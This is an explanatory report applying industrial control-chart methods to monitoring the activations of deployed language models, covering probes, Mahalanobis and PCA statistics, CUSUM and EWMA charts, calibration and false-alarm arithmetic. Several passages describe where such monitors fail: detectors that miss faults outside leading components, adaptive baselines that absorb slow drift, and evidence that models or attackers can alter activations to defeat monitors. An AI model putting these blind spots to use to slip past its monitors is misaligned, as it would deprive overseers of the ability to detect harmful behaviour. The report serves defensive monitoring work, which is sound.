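# Industrial Fault Detection Applied to Drift in the Activations of Deployed Language Models

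## Basic ideas of process monitoring and of model activations

Statistical process monitoring is a family of methods for deciding, from measurements of a running process, whether it still works as it did during a period when it was working well. Its main tool is the control chart, which plots a measured quantity over time with an upper and a lower limit. When a point falls outside the limits, someone inspects the process. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the chart in 1924, and factories, chemical plants and hospitals still use it and its many variants. Deployed language models also produce quantities that can be monitored. For every piece of text it reads or writes, a model computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, and researchers have begun to monitor these for signs that someone is misusing the model or that the model itself is malfunctioning. Whether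 these methods work on activations is an open question, and the answer depends in good part on what "normal" means for an industrial process and for a language model.

### Ordinary variation and causes worth finding

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, started from an exercise in which a person writes the letter a repeatedly, trying to make every copy identical. The copies differ because the paper is not quite smooth, the pencil lead is not quite uniform, and many other influences act that nobody could list. But one person's letters vary within a range, and that range differs recognisably from the next person's. Shewhart used this as a model of a controlled process, meaning one whose future variation we can predict, within limits, from its past. A controlled process still varies, and the manufacturer has to decide how much of the variation to leave to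 chance.

Shewhart distinguished chance causes, the unknown background influences that always act, from assignable causes, which an engineer can find and remove, such as a bad batch of raw material. Most people now call them common causes and special causes, the terms used in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971) by W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who edited Shewhart's later lectures. In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, Shewhart (1939) defined an assignable cause as one that an engineer can find by experiment for less than finding it is worth, so a change in prices can move a cause from one category to the other.

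No theorem guarantees that a point outside the limits has a findable cause, and Shewhart held that only experience could justify the limits. One trial in the 1931 book used 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of a new insulating material, which Shewhart averaged in groups of four, in the order they were made. Several averages fell outside the limits. The engineers found and removed several causes of variation, and in the next series every point stayed inside. Considerable further work found no other causes. On about thirty kinds of mass-produced telephone parts, the average share of defective items fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926, as engineers tracked down the causes behind the alarms. Shewhart called the telephone evidence one-sided because it shows that alarms lead to causes, but not whether there are also causes to find when no alarm is raised. Evidence from any monitor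 is limited in the same way if its owners investigate only after an alarm.

Much of the evidence of trouble was in the order of the measurements. When Shewhart later wrote the 204 resistance values on chips, drew them from a bowl at random and charted them again, the signs of trouble disappeared. A monitor that scores each item separately does not use the evidence in their order.

### Fit first, then watch

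Practitioners set up a chart in two phases. In Phase I they collect past data, look for outliers and trends, discard the points they can trace to a special cause, and fit a statistical description to the rest. In Phase II they hold the limits fixed and plot new data as they arrive. The usual limits lie three standard errors either side of the mean. For a stable process whose plotted values are uncorrelated and normally distributed, this gives about 3 false alarms per 1,000 points. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) point out in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that without the normal distribution, these limits guarantee only that no more than about 11% of points will fall outside. For skewed data they advise setting the limit at a percentile of the data from normal operation. A "1% false-alarm" threshold on a language-model monitor is also a percentile of this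 kind.

When a fitted model describes normal behavior, Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend splitting the Phase I data into one part for fitting the model and another for setting the limits, based on how far ordinary data deviate from the model. Model monitoring uses the same split under different names. The reference set is the data that define normal, and the calibration set is the benign examples used to set the alarm threshold.

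They also add a phase at each end. In Phase 0, the practitioner chooses and cleans the data. Someone who monitors a machine's vibration must first separate the hours of operation from the hours of maintenance and energy-saving, or the description of normal behavior will mix all three. In Phase III, the practitioner checks whether the Phase I description still fits and refits it if necessary. A monitoring system for escalators may need this because new escalators join it, maintenance policies change and parts degrade. A rise in false alarms is one sign that refitting is due, but more alarms can also mean more faults, so the practitioner has to investigate whether the alarms are false.

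Detection, which raises the alarm, establishes only that something has changed. Isolation then finds which variable or component changed, diagnosis determines what kind of fault caused the change, and correction fixes it. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, give an example with three strongly correlated measurements from a chemical process. They estimated the means and correlations from 100 time points during which the process was stable. At the 101st point, a statistic combining all three measurements crossed its limit, and two graphical methods both pointed to the third measurement.

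Isolating a detected fault is much harder when there are dozens of variables. In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz (2002) give one reason, which is that a plant's control loops pull the disturbed variables back to their set points while the fault persists, so the fault may be visible in the data only briefly. They write that purely statistical methods detect faults well but are inherently limited in determining which fault occurred, especially when the fault is new or several occur together.

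Operators do best to write an action plan for alarms before any occur. In some plants, the plan is to stop the line. Often nobody can stop the process, so the plan is to watch it more closely. An operator of a language model can similarly withhold a reply, send the conversation to a reviewer, or withdraw an update.

### Activations, probes and normal-data detectors

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the vector at the top of the stack. An activation is the vector for a given token at a given layer.

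In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They chose the layer by comparing layers on held-out data. It produces a vector of 8,192 coordinates for each token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens yields about eight million numbers. The model already computes these numbers in order to answer, so a monitor that reuses them needs very little extra computation. They estimate that it needs about a millionth of the computation required to run a second language model as the monitor.

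McKenzie and colleagues' monitor is a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from labelled activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. To get labelled examples, they had another model, GPT-4o, write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. Because a conversation has many tokens and the monitor must produce one score, they also compared ways to combine information across tokens. Plain and weighted averages over all the tokens did best, and using only the last token did consistently poorly.

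A normal-data detector needs no examples of the fault. Its builder fits it to activations from benign traffic only, and it scores each new activation by how far it lies from their distribution. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the normal data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction. A small deviation in a direction where normal activations hardly vary can therefore score higher than a large one in a direction where they vary widely. Chemical plants apply the same idea to sensor readings, using two statistics, T² and Q.

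The normal-data detector is the counterpart of the control chart. Fitting it corresponds to Phase I, with activations in place of temperatures and pressures. A probe is more like a classifier trained on records of past breakdowns. It can recognise only what resembles its labelled examples, but its alarms point to a named property. A normal-data detector may catch a fault that nobody has seen before, but it will also respond to anything else that is new. Both methods produce a score, and somebody has to choose the control limit.

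### Error rates, and why AUROC can mislead

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of harmful cases that do. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 benign conversations and 100 harmful ones. It scores 960 of the benign conversations below 0.5 and the other 40, perhaps questions from security professionals, between 0.8 and 0.9. It scores 30 of the harmful conversations above 0.9 and the other 70 between 0.6 and 0.7.

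With the threshold at 0.55, the monitor catches every harmful conversation and raises 40 false alarms, for a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Each pair of detection and false-alarm rates is an operating point. Benign traffic usually far outnumbers harmful traffic, so a 4% false-alarm rate may produce more alarms than anyone can review. If the operator can accept only 1%, the threshold must rise to between 0.8 and 0.9, and the detection rate drops to 30%.

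Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Here 30% of the harmful cases score above every benign case and 70% score above 960 out of 1,000, so the AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.972, which looks excellent. A second monitor might place 97 of the 100 harmful conversations above every benign one and the remaining 3 below every benign one. Its AUROC is 0.97, practically the same, but it can detect 97% of the harmful conversations with no false alarms, while the first monitor can detect only 30%. The AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

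Monitors can miss many cases when their false-alarm rate has to be low. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggested using the probe as a first filter, with a false-alarm rate that might be as high as 20–40%, and checking the cases it flags with a monitor that uses more compute.

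### What can move the activations

A model's activations depend only on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on the tokens up to that point. If the weights are frozen, the same input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences caused by the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Random sampling affects which token comes next, and so the later input, but it does not change the activations of existing tokens. A frozen model does not wear as a bearing does, so "drift" in such a model means drift in its inputs or context. This includes everything that reaches the model as tokens: users' prompts, the operator's standing instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs, and earlier turns of the conversation.

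Many changes in activations are harmless. When an operator opens an assistant to customers in a new country, prompts arrive in a language that the reference set hardly contains. A long conversation shifts the activations more gradually because every turn adds to the context, and by the hundredth turn the model may be working under conditions that a reference set of short exchanges doesn't cover. A model update changes the weights themselves, so the same prompts give different vectors, and the whole description of normal can go out of date within hours. Any such change is benign drift if it lasts and brings no harmful behaviour.

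Harmful changes can also enter through either the input or the weights. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. It acts entirely through the input and may last for a single message. Misbehaviour acquired in training is stored in the weights. One form is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A routine update can introduce such misbehaviour, and if the developer then collects a new reference set, that set will include the fault as normal behaviour. The misbehaviour can also stay hidden until a particular input triggers it. Knowing whether the input or the weights changed therefore helps with fault isolation, but it does not show whether the change is harmful.

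*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the deployment of language models as a problem of statistical process control and lists many of the same disturbances: shifting prompts and users, changing retrieval sources, model updates and adversarial use. Successive interactions also depend on one another because users react to earlier answers, so control limits derived for independent observations become less reliable. Xie would chart a score based on visible prompts, responses and feedback, and would treat internal representations as an optional refinement because they are specific to one model and often unavailable to the analyst. These restrictions are decisive for a customer who rents access to a model. They matter less to a developer who runs the model and can read every layer, but the developer must still check at each update whether the old reference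 set remains valid.

The correspondence between the two settings is close enough to be useful, with some slack in every row.

| In a plant | In a language model | Where the likeness is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Activation | A sensor measures a known quantity; a single coordinate of an activation usually has no known meaning |
| Normal operation | Benign traffic | A plant has set points; users may ask about anything |
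| Fault | Harmful behaviour | A jailbreak has an author, who can keep trying until one gets past the monitor |
| Plant change, such as new equipment | Model update | New equipment may affect a few sensors; an update can shift every coordinate |

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

An alarm in either column means a departure from normal, which does not by itself make a product bad. Shewhart used tolerance limits to judge whether a finished piece conforms to its specification, and control limits, which generally lie inside them, to decide whether to investigate the process. A piece outside the control limits can still be acceptable, and so can a conversation. For example, a question about medieval Icelandic law may lie far from everything in the reference set and be harmless. Training on labelled examples does not remove this difficulty. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to find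 high-stakes conversations, and a patient who asks about a drug dose is in one but is doing nothing wrong.

The opposite case, harm that looks normal, is more worrying. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research statement from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguishes an unusual input from unusual handling of an input, since a model might handle an innocuous input abnormally or an outlier normally. ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake, the predicted picture stays the same and only the reason for it changes. ARC wants to detect that change of reason, which requires a formal account of what an explanation is. It did not yet have one when it set out the plan. Distance from an average activation is a much cruder measure, and only experiments can show whether it would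 detect such a change.

Shewhart's engineers could measure the finished piece directly with a gauge. For a language model, we have to rely instead on a judgement, by people or by another model, about whether the behaviour was harmful. Any activation monitor has to be checked against these judgements to find out how often its alarms coincide with harm and how much harm occurs while the activations look normal.

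## The theory of control limits for many variables, and its assumptions

An engineer with 42 sensors could keep 42 separate control charts. With three-sigma limits and independent, normally distributed readings, at least one chart would raise a false alarm at about 11% of time points. Separate charts also miss any fault that breaks the relation between two sensors while both readings stay in their usual ranges. Plants therefore commonly monitor their sensors together using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which variables tend to vary together.

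### PCA monitoring, step by step

The engineer starts with a reference set of *n* observations of *p* variables, subtracts each variable's mean, and divides by its standard deviation. This puts a pressure in bars and a temperature in degrees on the same scale. PCA then finds *p* directions at right angles to one another, called components. The variance of the data along each component is called its eigenvalue, written λ. The engineer keeps the *a* components with the largest eigenvalues, often choosing *a* so that they cover about 95% of the total variance.

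A new standardised observation z has a score tᵢ on each component, which is its coordinate along that direction. T² adds up the squared scores on the retained components, each divided by its normal variance:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

To get Q, the engineer rebuilds the observation from the retained scores alone, calls the result ẑ, and adds up the squared errors:

Q = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (zₚ − ẑₚ)²

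*Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (Nguyen Duy, Gabauer and Nikzad-Langerodi, 2022) explains that a high T² means the observation fits the usual correlations but is extreme, while a high Q means the correlations have changed.

Each statistic needs its own limit. If the data are normal and the engineer knows their true mean and correlations, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with a degrees of freedom, and its 99th percentile gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. For Q there is an approximation due to Jackson and Mudholkar, which uses the discarded eigenvalues:

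Q limit = θ₁ × [1 − θ₂h(1 − h)/θ₁² + c√(2θ₂h²)/θ₁]^(1/h)

Here θ₁ is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, θ₂ is the sum of their squares, and θ₃ is the sum of their cubes. The exponent h is 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²), and c is 2.33 for a 99% limit.

An example with two variables can be worked by hand. Suppose a vessel's temperature averages 80 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, its pressure averages 5.0 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The first component, in which both rise together, has variance 1.9, and the second, in which one rises while the other falls, has variance 0.1. The engineer keeps the first component, which covers 95% of the total variance. The 99% limits are then 6.63 for T² and 0.66 for Q.

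Now the sensors read 83 °C and 4.9 bar, which are 1.5 and −0.5 standard deviations from their means. Neither is unusual alone. The score on the retained component is (1.5 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.71, so T² = 0.71²/1.9 = 0.26, far below its limit. The rebuilt observation is (0.5, 0.5), the errors are 1 and −1, and Q = 2.0, three times its limit. The vessel is hotter than usual while its pressure is lower than usual, which could mean a leak or a bad gauge. If both sensors instead read 2.8 standard deviations high, Q is zero and T² is 8.3, so only the T² chart raises an alarm.

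*MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (Lippi, Johard and Landucci, 2026) describes a fault of the Q kind in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark. One of the feeds was cut off, and the plant's controllers compensated. The responses of reactor pressure and the cooling valve, each taken alone, stayed inside bands fitted to normal runs. Q rose, but T² values overlapped with those from normal operation.

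Running two charts also gives two chances of a false alarm, so if each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the overall rate is nearly 2%. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes* (2023) treats the two statistics as independent and sets the rate for each at 1 − √(1 − α), where α is the rate wanted for the pair. For α = 1%, each chart's rate is about 0.5%.

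Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) give an example of more realistic size in *OperAItor*, where language-model agents handle faults in a simulated chemical plant. Their monitor reads 34 process measurements and 8 controller outputs. They fitted it to 3,040 samples of normal operation and kept 23 components, which cover 95.6% of the variance. The theoretical 99% limits were 42.1 for T² and 4.78 for Q. For each statistic, they used the larger of the theoretical limit and the 99th percentile in the training data, which gave 67.9 and 5.07. More than 1% of the training samples must therefore have exceeded the theoretical T² limit, even in a simulation, which Vyas and Mercangöz attribute to the data not being quite normally distributed.

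### T² is a Mahalanobis distance

If the engineer keeps all p components, T² is exactly the squared Mahalanobis distance. The correlation matrix R has the components as its eigenvectors, so its inverse has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1/λᵢ, and therefore

z R⁻¹ zᵀ = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₚ²/λₚ

With fewer components, T² is the same distance measured only within the retained directions. For the vessel, the full squared distance is 0.26 + 2.0/0.1 = 20.3, above the 99% limit of 9.2 for two variables, so the full distance detects the fault.

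Several activation detectors use this score. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the mean and covariance of trusted activations at each layer and scores test activations by their Mahalanobis distance. It also evaluates a variant that measures distance only along the top principal components, which is the same as T². *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector that runs while the model generates its reply, projects activations with PCA, then measures their distance from a benign reference set and from a malicious one.

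A detector that projects in this way and ignores the remainder is a T² chart without a Q chart. It would give the vessel fault a score of 0.26. Experiments could show whether harmful activations differ mainly inside or outside the leading components, but only if they compute Q.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

T² and Q charts test each observation separately. To compare them with charts that use the order of the data, engineers use the average run length, which is the mean number of observations until an alarm. If every observation independently has a probability q of raising an alarm, the average run length is 1/q. Three-sigma limits on a normal variable give q = 0.0027, so false alarms are about 370 observations apart on average, but the chance of one within the first 100 observations is 24%.

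After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the same chart still takes 44 observations on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here yₜ is the standardised observation, and the chart raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. A mirror-image sum detects decreases. Subtracting k makes the sum tend to fall while the process is normal, and the floor at zero prevents a long normal period from delaying a later alarm.

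Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (Parakulum and Li, 2025) presents the CUSUM as a running likelihood ratio, which leads to this rule. For a shift of δ standard deviations, each observation adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability density after the shift to its density before the shift. For normal data this equals δ(yₜ − δ/2), which is δ times the CUSUM increment with k = δ/2. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, no chart with the same average run length between false alarms detects a shift of that size faster.

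The other common chart is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), in which the newest observation xₜ gets weight w and the past gets the rest:

Eₜ = w xₜ + (1 − w) Eₜ₋₁

The limits of an EWMA chart settle at L × σ × √(w/(2 − w)) either side of the normal mean, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. In an example from a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean of a simulated process rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth observation. None of the fifteen points crosses a three-sigma limit. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 climbs from 0.14 at the seventh observation to 5.91 at the twelfth, where it passes h and raises an alarm. An EWMA with w = 0.2 raises one at the tenth.

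The chapter also gives average run lengths for independent normal data:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (w = 0.2) | EWMA (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.95 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the three-sigma chart and raises fewer false alarms, but it is slightly slower to detect a shift of three standard deviations. The EWMA with w = 0.4 has the same false-alarm performance as the three-sigma chart and is at least as fast at every shift listed. However, Parakulum and Li warn that an EWMA's performance depends heavily on the weight, and that an engineer who does not know what shift to expect may choose a poor weight.

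For language models, the choice of chart depends on how long the harm lasts. An accumulating chart suits a bad update, which can shift the scores of every later conversation slightly. A jailbreak that lasts for one message affects only one observation, and averaging it with harmless neighbours dilutes it. Just after a repair, engineers can start the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average run length between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. The same setting seems an obvious choice for the period just after a model update.

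### The assumptions, and what plants do when they fail

All these limits and run lengths rest on assumptions. Plants violate most of them too, and for all but one, engineers have a remedy.

| Assumption | Industrial remedy |
|---|---|
| Enough samples to estimate every correlation | Covariance shrinkage, diagonal covariance, projection |
| Known mean and covariance | Wider limits for small samples |
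| Normal distribution | Limits taken from the data, including conformal limits |
| Independent observations | Charts of forecast errors, dynamic PCA, block bootstrap |
| One normal regime | A model for each regime, or adjustment for measured conditions |
| A normal regime that stays where it is | Adaptive charts |
| A process that does not respond to its monitor | None |

### More dimensions than samples

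Vyas and Mercangöz had about 72 reference samples for each variable. A single layer of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has about 33.6 million distinct entries. With 1,000 benign activations, the full Mahalanobis distance is undefined, because the formula divides by the estimated variance, which is exactly zero in at least 7,193 directions.

Having somewhat more samples than dimensions isn't enough either. Suppose a builder has 10,000 independent benign activations with normally distributed coordinates. The squared distance averages about 8,191 on the activations used for fitting, which is an algebraic identity. It averages about 45,400 on new benign activations, because the fitted matrix understates the variance in many directions. If the builder sets the threshold on the fitting data, practically every new conversation triggers an alarm. A separate calibration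 set corrects the false-alarm rate, but the score remains noisy.

Covariance shrinkage replaces the estimated matrix S with a mixture, (1 − s)S + s m I, where I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance and s lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest eigenvalues, so the distance is no longer greatly inflated in directions where the sample happened to vary little. At s = 1 the mixture contains no information about correlations. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates s from the data. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) needed it with only six features and 150 rows, and in one of its settings the method gave s = 0.79.

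Shrinkage can greatly reduce sensitivity. With s = 0.79, the correlation of 0.9 in the vessel example becomes 0.19, and the squared distance of the faulty reading falls from 20.3 to 2.9, well inside the limit. With a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variances and sets every correlation to zero, the squared distance is 2.5. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) recommends the diagonal version for plants with many variables and few samples, since two observations are enough to estimate a variance. The "Quirky" experiments also included a diagonal version, for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The diagonal version is stable and takes little computation, but it will miss a fault that shows only in the correlations.

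Projection handles the vessel better, provided the builder keeps the Q chart. Q needs far fewer samples because it involves no matrix inverse, but it loses sensitivity in high dimensions. If 8,000 discarded directions have equal variance, their ordinary variation adds up, and a fault along one of them must be about 17 standard deviations before the average Q reaches its 99% limit. The full Mahalanobis distance has the same problem in 8,192 dimensions, even when the covariance is known perfectly. Remedies for scarce samples do not restore this sensitivity, and a builder who knows roughly where to look is better off monitoring fewer directions.

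### Small samples and heavy tails

The chi-squared limit for T² assumes a known mean and covariance. When an engineer estimates them from n samples of p variables, the correct limit is p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p)) times a percentile of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom (*Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, 2012). For ten variables and 30 samples, this raises the 99% limit from 23.2 to about 50. Using 23.2 anyway would raise the average false alarm rate from the intended 1% to about 19%.

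That correction still assumes normally distributed data, and there is little reason to expect this from a mixture of languages, topics and tasks. One alternative is to take the limit from the data. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) fits a smooth curve to the observed T² and Q values and uses the 99% point as the limit. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, proposes using conformal prediction for control charts. The builder fits any anomaly detector, scores a separate calibration set of n cases, sorts the scores in ascending order, and takes as the limit the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This guarantees that a new fault-free case exceeds the limit with probability at most α, whatever the distribution.

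The same calculation can go on a chart as a p-value, which is the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. An alarm is raised when the p-value falls below α. An operator can read the chart without knowing anything about the detector.

The rule's position must not exceed n, the number of cases, so a strict limit requires many cases. Matching the 0.27% rate of a three-sigma chart takes at least 370, and a rate of 0.1% takes at least 999. Also, α is an average over many possible calibration sets, so the true false-alarm rate for an operator's single set can differ from it. With 99 cases and α = 1%, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3%. With 999 cases, it will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

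Conformal limits assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and new cases is equally probable. They do not require a normal distribution. Burger describes exchangeability as a formal version of a stable process. New kinds of traffic violate this assumption, as does treating every token in a conversation as a separate calibration case.

### Tokens and turns that depend on one another

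A token's activation depends strongly on the tokens before it. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation in two language models. The activations also occupied more dimensions as the text went on, and the correlations differed from one position to another. A single mean and covariance for all positions is therefore wrong even for ordinary prose.

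The correlation between activations also depends on the layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this correlation at different distances in five open models and found that its sum over all distances rose with depth. Part of the sum comes from a constant offset that each text has, and when they subtracted each text's average, the sum levelled off in the second half of the network. More tokens from the same conversation do not average this offset away, so a thousand tokens from one conversation are a poor guide to how the next conversation will score. The effective sample size for calibration is therefore closer to the number of conversations than the number of tokens.

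Dependence distorts the accumulating charts most. For example, a score might have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, falling by a tenth with each further token. The standard deviation of an EWMA with w = 0.2 would then be about 2.5 times what the formula for independent data gives. The EWMA would fall outside the limits in the table above about 24% of the time when nothing had changed, instead of 0.3%.

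Engineers have long known that successive readings can depend on each other. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes charts of forecast errors, where a model predicts each observation from earlier ones and the engineer monitors only the error. It also describes dynamic PCA, which reduces the effect of dependence by including earlier readings as extra variables. Lubana and colleagues use a method close to forecast-error charting for activations. They split each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part, and assume only that the new part is uncorrelated over time. They designed this method for interpreting models, but a monitor could chart the new part.

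Lasting shifts can be hard to detect from forecast errors, in plants as well as in language models. If successive values have a correlation of 0.9, a lasting shift appears at full size in the first forecast error but at only a tenth of its size in every later one, because later forecasts are based on values that already include the shift. A harmful conversation that continues in the same vein would likewise become predictable.

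A moving-block bootstrap corrects the control limit for short-term dependence without changing the score. Maes, Neumann and Gertheiss (2026) used one for a railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium, in *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM*. They monitored one of the bridge's natural vibration frequencies with a multivariate EWMA, which smooths a vector of scores and then computes T² from the result. To set the limit, they joined random blocks of three consecutive days from the reference period, which preserved this dependence. They repeated this 100,000 times and chose the limit that gave an average of 500 days between false alarms. For a language model, the natural block would be a whole conversation.

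Conversations are also short, which makes average run length hard to measure. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, point out that the conventional estimate uses only the sequences in which an alarm occurred. Suppose a chart has a true average run length of 370 turns and every conversation ends after 50. The alarms would come at about turn 25 on average, so an analyst who used that average would conclude that the chart gives false alarms far more often than it does. Miyagawa and Ebihara treat a sequence that ends without an alarm as medical statisticians treat a patient who leaves a study alive. This reduces the bias, but it can't supply information about turns that no conversation reaches, and in this example it would give an average of about 47 turns, still far below 370. For short conversations, the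 chance of a false alarm per conversation, about 13% in this example, is probably more useful.

### Many kinds of normal, and a normal that moves

A single mean and covariance can be a very poor description of normal traffic when there are two kinds of it. Suppose that along some direction, activations from half the traffic centre on −3 and those from the other half on +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 3.2. An activation at exactly 0 gets the lowest possible score, although the model rarely produces one there, since 0 is three standard deviations from the centre of each group.

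Plants also have different regimes, for example when they change product or throughput. *Monitoring multimode processes* updates a PCA model for each new regime while preserving what the model learned about earlier ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guardrail for applications built on language models, computes separate means for safe and unsafe prompts and one shared covariance. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar only if the prompt is far from both means.

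If the regime varies continuously, an engineer can adjust for whatever drives it. The Leuven bridge stiffens in frost, and its readings also vary more. When Maes and colleagues adjusted only the mean for temperature, they got 17 alarms in a reference period of nearly two years, 14 of them on days at or below 2 °C. When they also let the covariance vary with temperature and set the limit with the block bootstrap, they got one. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed. In eighteen months of later data, the new chart raised eight alarms. The first three coincided with or directly followed a rail replacement that the old chart had missed. The other five were probably false, whereas the design implied about one false alarm.

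An operator of a language model could adjust in the same way for language, application or conversation length. This is harder than for a bridge, where engineers can measure temperature and the few other conditions that matter, because nobody has a complete list of such conditions for language. Each regime also needs its own calibration set, so twenty regimes at a false-alarm rate of 0.27% need at least 7,400 calibration conversations in total.

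Adaptive charts are for a normal state that moves slowly. Moving-window PCA, for instance, keeps refitting the model to recent data. (Parakulum and Li's "adaptive" CUSUM is a different thing. It estimates the size of the shift and leaves the baseline fixed.) The danger is that the chart adapts to a slow fault as well. The simplest adaptive baseline shows how:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + g(xₜ − mₜ₋₁)

If the process drifts by r at each observation, the baseline eventually trails it by a constant r/g. With g = 0.01 and a drift of 0.002 standard deviations per observation, the process moves ten standard deviations in 5,000 observations, but the baseline trails it by only 0.2. A three-sigma chart around the moving baseline would raise an alarm about once every 310 observations, hardly more often than the once every 370 expected when nothing is wrong.

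A second chart using the original baseline would easily catch this drift, but it would also raise an alarm for every lasting harmless change. The baseline was made adaptive to avoid those alarms. No choice of g can resolve this, because the recursion contains no information about harm. Someone has to check whether the change is benign before moving the baseline.

### A process that responds to its monitor

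The remaining assumption is that a process behaves the same whether or not it is monitored. Textbooks seldom state this because it seems natural in a factory, where installing a vibration chart does not change how a worn bearing vibrates. The nearest industrial case is a control loop that hides a fault by compensating for it, as in the Tennessee Eastman example, but the controller responds to the temperature or the pressure and would do the same if nobody were monitoring. With language models, there is evidence that both models and attackers can alter activations in ways that defeat some monitors. This evidence includes experiments by Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*.

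The false-alarm rate depends only on benign traffic, and benign users have no reason to care where the threshold lies, so the theory of control limits still applies to that rate. The detection rate and the detection delay depend on what the harmful cases look like. Every figure for a shifted process in the table of run lengths assumes that the size of the shift does not depend on the chart. If an attacker can choose the shift after learning about the limit, a detection rate measured on a fixed collection of past attacks is likely to be too optimistic, and a larger calibration set will not correct it.

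## The arithmetic of false alarms

Three-sigma limits give a false alarm on about 0.27% of readings. A plant that plots one reading an hour would get one false alarm about every 15 days, which an engineer can easily investigate. A language-model service that scored a million requests a day with the same limits would get about 2,700 false alarms a day. Harmful requests are also rare, so nearly all of the service's alarms would be false.

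### A million requests a day

Suppose that 100 of the million requests are harmful and that the monitor detects 70% of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 70 | 0.7% |
| 0.27% | 2,700 | 70 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 70 | 6.5% |

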